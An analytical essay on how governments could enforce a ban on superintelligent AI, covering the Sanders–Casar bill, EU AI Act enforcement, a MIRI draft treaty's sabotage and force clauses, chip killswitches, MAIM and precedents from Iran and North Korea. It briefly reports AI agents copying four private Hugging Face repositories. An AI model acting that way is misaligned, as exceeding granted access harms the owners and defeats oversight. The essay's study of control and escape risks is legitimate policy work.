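After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call. The plan would let officials object before a model exists. The department would also monitor systems throughout their development and use.

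### The penalties

The bill combines measures against the system, the company and the people who run it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes most of them:

| Target | Measure |
|---|---|
| AI system | Orders to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative |
| Company | Loss of authorisation to operate |
| Property | Forfeiture of intellectual property and assets associated with a violation |
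| Individuals | Fines and up to 20 years in prison for certain company decision-makers, and for people outside companies, who act recklessly |

In their summaries, the sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as forced dissolution, cancellation of the company's charter and a permanent end to its business.

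Forfeiture may be more useful than dissolution. If a court closed a company and its creditors sold what was left, a rival could buy the chips, hire the staff and carry on with the same model. A government that seized the model weights could destroy them. An order to disable a system would work only if it came before anyone copied the weights abroad.

The prison terms apply more narrowly than some headlines suggested. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Prosecutors would have a strong case against a chief executive who let a run continue after an auditor warned that it was about to pass 10²⁵ operations without approval. An engineer who wrote part of the training code without knowing the total would probably not be guilty.

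This standard protects honest employees, but it also lets executives escape liability by not asking questions. American food law closes that gap by punishing managers who had the power to prevent a violation and failed to. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 over rats in a company warehouse. Few legislators would accept the same rule if it carried a 20-year sentence, so an AI law might combine a small penalty for negligence with a severe one for recklessness.

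Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some American weapons offences carry that maximum, though building a nuclear weapon without authority carries at least 25 years. A closer parallel is in financial law, where an executive who wilfully certifies false company accounts has faced up to 20 years in prison since 2002. A similar rule for AI could require a named executive to certify the size and safety of every large training run, which would make it harder for that executive to claim ignorance later.

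The threat of prison might not deter someone who expected to control the first superintelligence, and with it the world. But that person would need engineers, bankers, chip suppliers and electricity companies, most of whom would gain too little to risk prison. The penalties would therefore work mainly by depriving a project of help. They would deter these helpers only if the helpers expected inspectors to find the project, and a small hidden project could manage with fewer helpers.

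### The bill's international clause and status

The bill would make it US policy to work against superintelligence through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department. Congress can tighten export controls by law, but it can't easily make a president negotiate. A treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. If the president rejected international rules, this clause would produce little beyond the export controls.

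Several current employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was needed.

The bill is still in committee and is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. If it hasn't passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Until some version passes, it creates no duty for anyone.

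### What the European Union can already do

The European Union's AI Act has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The Commission can proceed in steps:

1. It asks the provider for documents and information.
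2. If these aren't enough, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts, and the provider has to give them access.
3. It asks the provider to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk.
4. It can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
5. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a required measure.

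The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 million could in theory owe more than a year's revenue. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. The Act contains no prison terms.

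The Commission does not appear to have fined an AI developer or ordered a model off the market under these powers. It has held them for only a few months, and such cases are slow. Under a separate digital markets law, it opened proceedings against Apple and Meta in March 2024 and fined them in April 2025. A 13-month wait would be acceptable in a dispute about paperwork but dangerous if a model were improving itself, so the power to restrict a model matters more than the fine.

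A large company might treat the fine as a cost of business. If it expected a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected cost of a maximum fine would be 0.6% of its annual turnover. The 2025 US Senate bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Over a year, the minimum would come to $365 million, about 0.7% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion. Neither amount would necessarily outweigh the profit from having the best model, but exclusion from a market of about 450 million people might.

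The Act's main limitation for this purpose is that it regulates companies that put models on the European market, including foreign companies, which must appoint a representative in the EU. A developer that trained a model abroad and used it only for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen, might have no obligations under the Act. The Act also exempts AI developed or used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

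### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention covers more countries than EU law but has far weaker enforcement. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU have signed the convention, but signing doesn't make its duties binding. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. None of the signatories ratified it in the first year.

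The convention doesn't cover national defence, and governments needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments can decide whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or deal with them through "other appropriate measures". A large training run inside a company could therefore fall outside the convention until it had put people's rights at risk.

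Governments that join will report their progress to a conference of the members. The convention imposes no fines, trade restrictions or criminal penalties, and members are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. It does require members to provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, so a citizen might win a case under the national law that implements it.

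One clause that could still help campaigners requires each member to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. A government could cite that duty when proposing a law against superintelligence, but it could also carry out the assessment and decide to do nothing.

### Whether building superintelligence could be an international crime

The notes to MIRI's treaty text raise the possibility of drawing on the law of crimes against humanity, which include murder, enslavement and torture when they are part of a large attack on civilians. Anyone who knowingly built superintelligence would then be treated as having wronged all of humanity. The moral argument is clear if such a system would probably kill everyone, but existing law does not fit the conduct well.

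The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for such crimes. Prosecutors there have to prove four things:

- The accused committed or contributed to one of the listed acts, such as murder.
- The act formed part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.
- A state or organisation had a policy of carrying out that attack.
- The accused knew about the attack and generally acted with intent.

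A chief executive who trained a forbidden model that harmed nobody would have committed none of the listed acts. Even if the model later killed thousands of people, prosecutors would struggle to show that the company had a policy of attacking them. Recklessness, the standard in the Sanders and Casar bill, is usually not enough at the ICC. It is also unclear whether an ordinary company counts as an "organisation". When the Court approved an investigation in Kenya in 2010, one of the three judges dissented because he thought an organisation had to resemble a state.

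Member states of the International Criminal Court could make the training run itself a crime, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Two-thirds of them would have to adopt the amendment, and it would bind only those that accepted it. This can take years. Members agreed on a definition of the crime of aggression in 2010, but the Court could not try it until 2018.

The International Criminal Court can't try companies. It could try an American or Chinese citizen for a crime committed in a member country, even though the United States and China have never joined. But the rules for crimes newly added to its jurisdiction are narrower and would probably exclude citizens of non-members. The Court could then try them only if the Security Council referred the case, and both countries have a veto there.

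The International Criminal Court has no police. It issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin in March 2023, but Mongolia, a member state, didn't arrest him when he visited the following year. A technology executive would have less protection than a president, except perhaps in a country that regarded the executive's company as a national asset.

A duty to prosecute or extradite suspects would be more practical. The 1984 Convention against Torture, which both the United States and China have joined, obliges every member to make torture a crime and to try or extradite suspects found on its territory. Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, an engineer who built a forbidden model in one country could be arrested in any other member country. This would need no new court, and prosecutors could use the size of the training run as evidence. Defendants would get the ordinary protections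 of national law, including a chance to contest expert evidence about the model.

### Whether companies would move abroad

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. They fear that developers would move to a country with weaker rules. The United States would then lose jobs and tax revenue, and its officials would know less about the research. The pause could fail even if companies stayed, because foreign rivals could hire their staff and take over their customers.

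Governments can penalize companies that move abroad. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, left China soon after its launch in 2017 and for years claimed to have no headquarters. It still had American customers, and in November 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking US financial law and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Moving abroad didn't protect its founder, Changpeng Zhao, who served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, after a change of government.

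A government that controls access to a market has this kind of power over a company that needs sales to fund its next model. It has less over one that already has enough money, or a government willing to fund it. A developer that expected superintelligence within a year might also decide it could do without European or American sales until then.

Export controls on chips could stop such a company earlier. Sanders's March 2026 bill against new data centres would restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. A company that left the United States to avoid its rules would have trouble equipping a new data centre. The American government can extend such controls to many chips made abroad, because most advanced chip factories use American technology.

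Chip controls would be much better at preventing the largest projects than at enforcing the bill's 10²⁵ threshold. A training run of that size could be finished in 12 days on 10,000 H100s, which would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices. Smugglers have probably already taken at least ten times that many chips into China. A relocated company could also rent chips that were abroad before the controls began, unless the law covered remote use as well as sales. But to train a model well beyond today's best, the company would probably need far more chips, and would compete for them with every other customer outside the controls.

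Governments can also restrict people who move abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence, and several equipment companies quickly withdrew American staff from Chinese sites. An AI law could likewise apply to American researchers working abroad. It would not stop foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the field, or Americans willing to give up their citizenship.

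The objection that companies would relocate is therefore weaker when the United States and the EU act together, because few other markets could replace both. It is stronger against a small country acting alone, and against any law that does not cover chips. None of these measures would do much about a developer that already had its chips, staff and customers in China, because they would depend on a Chinese court enforcing the penalties or on pressure against the Chinese government.

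## Measures against states

A government that runs or shelters a forbidden project can ignore foreign fines and arrest warrants, so other governments would have to put pressure on the state itself. Most peaceful forms of pressure are slow. Diplomacy over Iran's nuclear programme took years, but MIRI estimates that a secret cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could pass the draft treaty's upper training limit in 28 hours. The choice of measure therefore depends on breakout time, which is how long a state that abandons an agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids.

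| Measure | Proposals that contain it | Who would decide | Where it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic protest | MIRI draft; Yudkowsky's warning before a strike | Any government | A state that broke a rule by mistake or fears exposure |
| Loss of treaty benefits | MIRI draft; book website's draft | The treaty's council | A state that depends on supervised access to chips |
| Chip export controls | Both drafts; the Sanders and Casar bill; Miotti's coalition | The governments of supplier countries | A state without advanced chip factories |
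| Sanctions and visa bans | MIRI draft | Each government, if the council calls for them or on its own | A state that depends on foreign trade and banks |
| Sabotage | MIRI draft; Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Any state with the means | A project that its rivals have located |
| Military force | MIRI draft; Yudkowsky | Any member of the treaty | A state that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons |

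### Protests, chips and sanctions

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a dispute begins with a notice to the accused government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. In five days, 10,000 H100s could complete about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, roughly what DeepSeek-R1 took. The procedure would suit a case where a company forgot to register some chips, but a government that moved quickly could finish a forbidden training run before its explanation was due. Scher and colleagues set the limit at half the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days because digital developments can spread quickly, and they concede that even five days may be too long.

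If the explanation doesn't satisfy the complaining state, the Executive Council takes up the case. Article XI lists four things it may do after finding a violation:

| Exact wording | Practical effect |
|---|---|
| "Require additional monitoring or restrictions on AI activities" | Inspectors could, for example, stay at a data centre permanently |
| "Require relinquishment of AI hardware" | The state would have to hand over chips |
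| "Call for sanctions" | Each member would decide whether to impose them |
| "Recommend Parties take Protective Actions under Article XII" | Each member would decide whether to use sabotage or force |

The Council could order the violator to take action but could only ask other members to punish it. Both steps would require consensus.

Member states would get supervised access to AI chips and could lose it for violations. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would also deny chips to states that never joined, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". This would matter a great deal to countries that have to import their AI chips, such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia, but less to China, which makes some of its own.

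Export controls also can't affect chips the violator already has, and they invite retaliation. In October 2025 China announced strict controls on rare earths, which makers of chips and chip equipment need. It suspended the controls for a year after the United States suspended a new export rule of its own. If the United States were the violator, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could withhold chipmaking machines, chips and memory. But all three depend on American military protection, so they would be very unlikely to try.

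Scher and colleagues mention a faster method, which they left out of the treaty text. American and Chinese officials could install "killswitches" in each other's chip clusters, so that either government could permanently disable the other's hardware, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either version would affect chips the violator already had, without an attack on its territory. But each government would be giving its main rival the power to cripple its AI industry in an unrelated dispute, for instance over Taiwan.

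Broader sanctions have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 and counted 40 as successes. Robert Pape, a political scientist, re-examined those 40 and accepted only five, because in most of the others the target had given in to force or had not given in. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, but this did not end the war in Ukraine. Visa bans are weaker still, though they might persuade some researchers to leave a forbidden project before they lost the chance of a career abroad.

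Sanctions would have more time to work if breakout took longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their treaty keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI. This makes the treaty less burdensome for everyone who obeys it, but leaves governments more dependent on sabotage and force against violators.

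### What the MIRI draft authorises

Article XII of the draft would allow a member to take "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI". These actions include "cyber operations to sabotage AI development", the seizure of chip clusters, and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". A member should first try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations".

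Each member would decide for itself whether to act, and the Council would review the action only afterwards, by consensus. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, the Council could not find the attack unjustified unless the American representative agreed.

The draft requires an action to be "necessary and proportionate" and forbids using it as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory. The attacking government must publish the target, the purpose and the conditions for stopping, but can delay this if necessary for security. The accused state could then end the attack by meeting those conditions, perhaps by surrendering its chips.

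The grounds for action are nonetheless very broad, because they cover violations of six articles, including the limits on research. In theory, a laboratory could become a target for testing a forbidden training method on a few chips. Bombing it would surely be disproportionate, but the government planning the attack would be the first to assess proportionality.

A state's position would depend on whether it had joined:

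| | Member | State that has withdrawn | State that never joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty not to develop superintelligence | Yes | Ends after 12 months' notice | None |
| Chance to explain under Article XI | Yes | No | No |
| AI chips | Allowed under supervision | Must be removed or disabled before it leaves | Suppliers would normally refuse to sell them |
| Exposure to Protective Actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
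| Promise not to retaliate | Yes | No longer applies | None |

Members would agree that proper Protective Actions are "not construed as an act of aggression or justification for the use of force". A state outside the treaty would not have agreed to this and would be free to treat an American strike as an act of war. Under Article XV, a former member "remains subject to Protective Actions", so leaving the treaty would not protect a country from them.

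Most arms treaties do not mention the possibility of force. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement, and because a written rule can include limits on abuse. Both arguments are reasonable, but governments might find this clause the hardest to defend in their own parliaments.

### Sabotage without a treaty

"Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM) would rely on much the same threat without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it in March 2025 and named it after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and survive. They expect the threat of sabotage to hold each government back, because a state that saw a rival close to dominance would fear for its own survival.

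The sabotage could become more severe by steps:

1. Spies gather information about the rival's project.
2. Agents or hackers covertly spoil a training run or damage its equipment.
3. The state openly attacks the data centre's computers, power supply or cooling.
4. If all that fails, it destroys the site with conventional weapons.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres away from cities, which would reduce deaths in a strike. The arrangement could restrain even a country that would never join a treaty.

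Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, uses the paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to criticize US government policy. In November 2025, an executive order compared the urgency of American AI research to that of the Manhattan Project. If the paper is right, a government that announces such an ambition gives its rivals a reason to attack.

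Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a US research institute, argued in 2025 that attacks on data centres might not stop an AI programme and could set off the war they were meant to prevent. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, focused on how hard it is to see a rival's progress. In the Cold War, each side could detect a missile launch and retaliate afterwards, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds. It may not know when that is close, because a breakthrough in algorithms wouldn't show up in satellite pictures.

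Uncertainty could lead a confident government to miss the decisive project, or a nervous one to attack an ordinary data centre. It is also unclear how long sabotage would delay a project. If hackers corrupted a training run, engineers could restart it from a saved copy, perhaps within days. The threat of sabotage would be most useful against very large projects that take months, so it might push governments towards smaller, hidden ones.

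MAIM also doesn't distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. A rival might be more eager to sabotage a superintelligence if its owners could control it, because it would then give them power. MAIM could therefore delay everyone, but it has no stage at which governments would agree that development was safe enough to resume.

### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two exceptions. States may defend themselves if an armed attack occurs, and the Security Council may authorise force to keep or restore international peace.

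The Council has wide freedom to decide what endangers peace. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, so it could say the same about a training run. It could then impose sanctions on any country, even one that had not joined an AI treaty. If sanctions were inadequate, it could authorise force, as it did in 1990 when it allowed a coalition to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait.

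Such a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A permanent member may veto even measures against itself. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, can therefore block measures against themselves or any state they choose to protect.

On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the Council that dialogue there "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (News, *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). He saw no reason to pause AI development and encouraged each country to regulate for itself. He was using "superintelligence" in Trump's sense of AI in general, so he was rejecting far more than a ban on ASI.

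MIRI's draft is meant to avoid the veto by having members accept Protective Actions in advance. A partial precedent is the African Union's founding treaty, which lets the organisation intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But an assembly of all the members makes that decision, while the MIRI draft would leave it to a single government. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, and a government under attack would probably say that it had withdrawn its consent. The members' advance consent would have no legal effect on a state that never joined.

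Membership also matters for milder sabotage. International law lets a state respond to another's violation with measures that would otherwise be illegal, provided that they are proportionate and don't involve force. A cyberattack that only deleted files might qualify if the target had broken the AI treaty, but there would be no violation to respond to if the target had never accepted the treaty's duties. A cyberattack that caused serious physical damage would count as force in either case. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law on cyberwarfare, counts Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, as a use of force.

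Even threatening a strike could be unlawful. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that if a particular use of force would be illegal, so is the threat to carry it out. That is a problem for MAIM, Yudkowsky's plan to warn violators in advance, and Miotti's call for the United States and its allies to "prevent and deter" superintelligence everywhere, because all three depend on the threat of force. Trade restrictions don't raise this difficulty, since states are generally free to stop selling to each other unless they have agreed otherwise.

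### Whether a data centre could justify self-defence

*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, published on the blog Future of Citizenship in October 2026, examines how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. Older cases and legal opinions make it fairly clear that a state could not claim self-defence against a data centre that is only training a model, which injures nobody abroad. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice limited "armed attack", the condition for self-defence, to the gravest uses of force and held that even supplying weapons to rebels did not amount to one.

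If an AI system shut down another country's hospitals and power stations and killed people, that could be serious enough. The attack on Hugging Face, in which agents copied four private repositories, was not nearly as serious as this standard requires. Even after a serious enough attack, the victim country would still have to show that a state was responsible or had failed to stop the system.

Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack. The usual test comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2005 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, accepted that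 self-defence covers imminent attacks, but said that more distant threats were for the Security Council. On that view, a state that felt threatened by a half-built data centre would probably have to go to the Council rather than attack it.

Supporters of a strike could answer that its timing should depend on when the last chance to act comes. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments judge imminence partly by the severity and probability of an attack, and by whether they will have another effective opportunity to prevent it. A government that shared Yudkowsky's fears would say that it will have no such opportunity once a superintelligence exists.

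This is their best legal argument, but it depends on evidence that the particular training run is likely to be fatal. Exceeding MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would not be such evidence, because developers had already trained at least 50 models above it by mid-2025 without a catastrophe. Bethlehem was also writing about intentional attacks, and a company losing control of its own system would be an accident.

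States can separately plead necessity in some emergencies of that sort. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. No government protested. But the ship was abandoned and on the high seas, while a data centre is on another state's territory and has people inside. Under the UN International Law Commission's rules, necessity cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental prohibitions, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them.

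Article XII of the MIRI draft invokes the Charter's right of self-defence and adds that it "may require pre-emptive actions", but doesn't mention the Charter's condition that an armed attack must occur. Lawyers often call action against an imminent attack "anticipatory" and action against a more remote danger "pre-emptive", and most consider pre-emptive action illegal. Grimal and Pollard (2022) argue that some pre-emptive actions could count as anticipatory if advanced AI helped governments judge necessity and last resort. Their argument concerns AI as an adviser to the defending state, and the journal's summary calls the position highly provocative.

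Governments have judged such strikes partly on political grounds. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but few governments objected when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. A leader who truly expected extinction would probably order a strike even if it were illegal, but could lose allies, airbases and shared intelligence as a result.

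### The airstrike passage and the risk of nuclear war

The best-known demand for force is in Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in TIME, which called for a worldwide end to large training runs. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted governments to fear a violation of the moratorium more than a war between states. He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was what it took to prevent large training runs.

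Some readers misread this as a call to use nuclear weapons on data centres. The serious objection is that even a conventional strike could lead to nuclear war. If American missiles hit a computing site near Beijing, Chinese commanders would have minutes to decide whether the strike was a limited action against AI or the start of an attack on their military communications. The government might feel forced to retaliate even if it understood that the strike was aimed only at AI.

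In a note added soon after the essay appeared, Yudkowsky replied that politics rests on force and that writers should say so openly. By 2026 he was also arguing that clear warnings would make retaliation unlikely. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and other powers all said they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a leader who disagreed with them would hesitate. It also accepts that saving humanity could justify limited military action, "or even war".

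The reply is persuasive when a small country faces a united group of great powers, but not when the suspected violator is one of those powers. Warnings also create an obligation to act on them. In 2012 President Obama said using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. After a sarin attack near Damascus the following year, he called off a strike and accepted a deal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and many governments concluded that American warnings meant less than they had thought.

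A rough calculation shows how far the choice depends on the estimate of danger. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Suppose that a strike would certainly stop a project, but might start a war that killed 5 billion:

- Expected deaths without the strike = 8.2 billion × the chance that the project causes extinction.
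- Expected deaths with the strike = 5 billion × the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war.
- The two are equal when the chance of war is about 1.6 times the chance of extinction.

Someone who gave the project a 10% chance of causing extinction would accept up to a 16% risk of nuclear war. If the chance of extinction were one in 1,000, the acceptable risk would fall to 0.16%, and few people would be confident that bombing China carried a risk that low. The extinction estimate has to cover only the suspected site, so it will be lower than an estimate for AI as a whole. A strike would destroy the chips but might still fail, because the engineers and copies of the model elsewhere could survive.

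The evidence for a strike could be wrong too. The MIRI drafters cite Operation Desert Fox, in which American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days in 1998 because it had obstructed weapons inspectors. The inspectors had to leave before the bombing and didn't return for almost four years. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because of intelligence that it had banned weapons, but found no stockpiles. A chip cluster would be even easier to misjudge from a distance, since the same building could serve a legal purpose.

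### The Baruch Plan

The first plan to control nuclear weapons would have denied states a veto over punishment. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. He insisted that violators be punished swiftly, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

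The United States would have given up its bombs only after the authority was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and work out controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

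Historians still argue about whether any plan could have succeeded, because Stalin wanted his own bomb. Some American officials thought at the time that the demand for punishment was a mistake. Dean Acheson, who had helped write the report on which Baruch based his plan, argued that punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. He thought a treaty's main use was to give other states early warning.

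The two drafts from Yudkowsky's circle differ in the same way. The version on the book's website lets a majority decide, which is closer to Baruch's view. The MIRI version, which gives the United States and China vetoes, is closer to Acheson's because it could still give each country early warning about the other.

### North Korea's withdrawal

A government can respond to inspections by starting to withdraw from the treaty that requires them, as North Korea did. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. When they asked to see two undeclared sites, the government gave the three months' notice that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires for withdrawal. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

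The US government considered bombing North Korea's Yongbyon reactor in 1994 but feared that North Korean artillery would devastate Seoul. It agreed instead to supply fuel oil and two safer reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production. The freeze lasted eight years, but the deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and claimed that only one day remained of the notice period it had suspended in 1993. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council within weeks, but China opposed strong measures. The Council adopted its first broad sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea went on to conduct five more tests, and the Council imposed more sanctions.

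Scher and colleagues say the sanctions on North Korea show that a state can still face penalties after leaving a treaty. They also admit that the penalties failed to change North Korea's course, so their draft would require a departing country to give up its chips during its notice period. But a government prepared to defy the Security Council would be unlikely to hand over its chips because a treaty required it. Almost four years passed between North Korea's exit and its first nuclear test, which was too short for the Council to act, and a state that already had a large chip cluster might need only weeks.

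### Iran from referral to war

Iran has faced every measure from protest to bombing. It never left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its case shows that treaty members can face these measures too.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | An opposition group reveals secret nuclear sites; diplomats negotiate; the IAEA's board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards duties |
| 2006 | The board reports Iran to the Security Council, which imposes its first sanctions in December |
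| About 2010 | Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroys many of Iran's centrifuges |
| 2015 | Iran accepts limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions |
| 2018 | The United States leaves the agreement; Iran later exceeds the limits |
| June 2025 | Israel bombs nuclear sites, and the United States joins nine days later |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions return |
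| 2026 | The United States and Israel are at war with Iran again |

The first sanctions came more than four years after Iran's secret sites became public, but they helped produce the 2015 agreement, under which Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and admitted more inspectors. The US government estimated that the agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time from a few months to about a year. The agreement broke down after the United States left, even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. A government considering an AI treaty might reasonably worry that complying would not protect it either.

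The 2015 agreement also prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If a participating state complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the step invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions.

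An AI treaty could copy this mechanism by agreeing on penalties in advance and suspending them for as long as members complied. This would shift the burden onto whoever wanted to protect a violator. It would be most useful against middle powers. The United States and China would each have to consent to penalties against themselves before joining, and could still ignore them afterwards.

Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme less than negotiation did. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had wrecked, then installed thousands more. The bombing of June 2025 did far greater damage, and the Pentagon estimated it had set the programme back by up to two years. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Many international lawyers rejected this claim because Iran had no nuclear weapon and no attack with one was imminent.

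*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* cites the American strike as a precedent and says this kind of enforcement "has worked before". That is hard to accept, at least in Iran's case, because war resumed within a year. Iran's parliament also suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 strikes, which made the country's enriched uranium harder to trace. A coalition that bombed one declared data centre would risk the same result, because the country might move its remaining chips to places inspectors had never visited.

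## Would the United States and China agree?

Vetoes and penalties would matter much less if the American and Chinese governments both wanted the same rule. Whether they do depends on how their leaders see the race to superintelligence. Leaders who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world have a reason to break any agreement, while those who think the winner might well lose control of it have a reason to keep the agreement if the other side does too.

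### Two versions of the race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, makes this difference precise. Suppose each government can either race to build superintelligence or hold back, and scores each outcome by how good it is for its own country. The scores below are invented to show the reasoning.

| One government's choice | Score if the other holds back | Score if the other races |
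|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, first game: winning is a prize | 4 | 1 |
| Race, second game: winning also risks disaster | 2 | 1 |

In the first game, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. It scores 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

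In the second game, racing alone pays only 2, so a government does best to hold back if its rival does. If the rival races, it still does better to race. This is a trust dilemma. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back:

- Holding back pays 3p on average.
- Racing pays 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p.
- 3p is larger than 1 + p when p is more than 1/2.

Each government should hold back once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

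The game leaders think they are in depends on how dangerous they think winning would be. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth 4 to the winner, and losing control of it scores 0, the same as defeat. Racing alone then averages less than 3 only if the chance of losing control is above 25%. At 10%, the lower end of Evan Hubinger's estimate for human extinction, it still averages 3.6, so a leader could accept his warning and race anyway. But if the leader thinks extinction is far worse than defeat and scores it at −16, a 10% chance lowers the average to 2.

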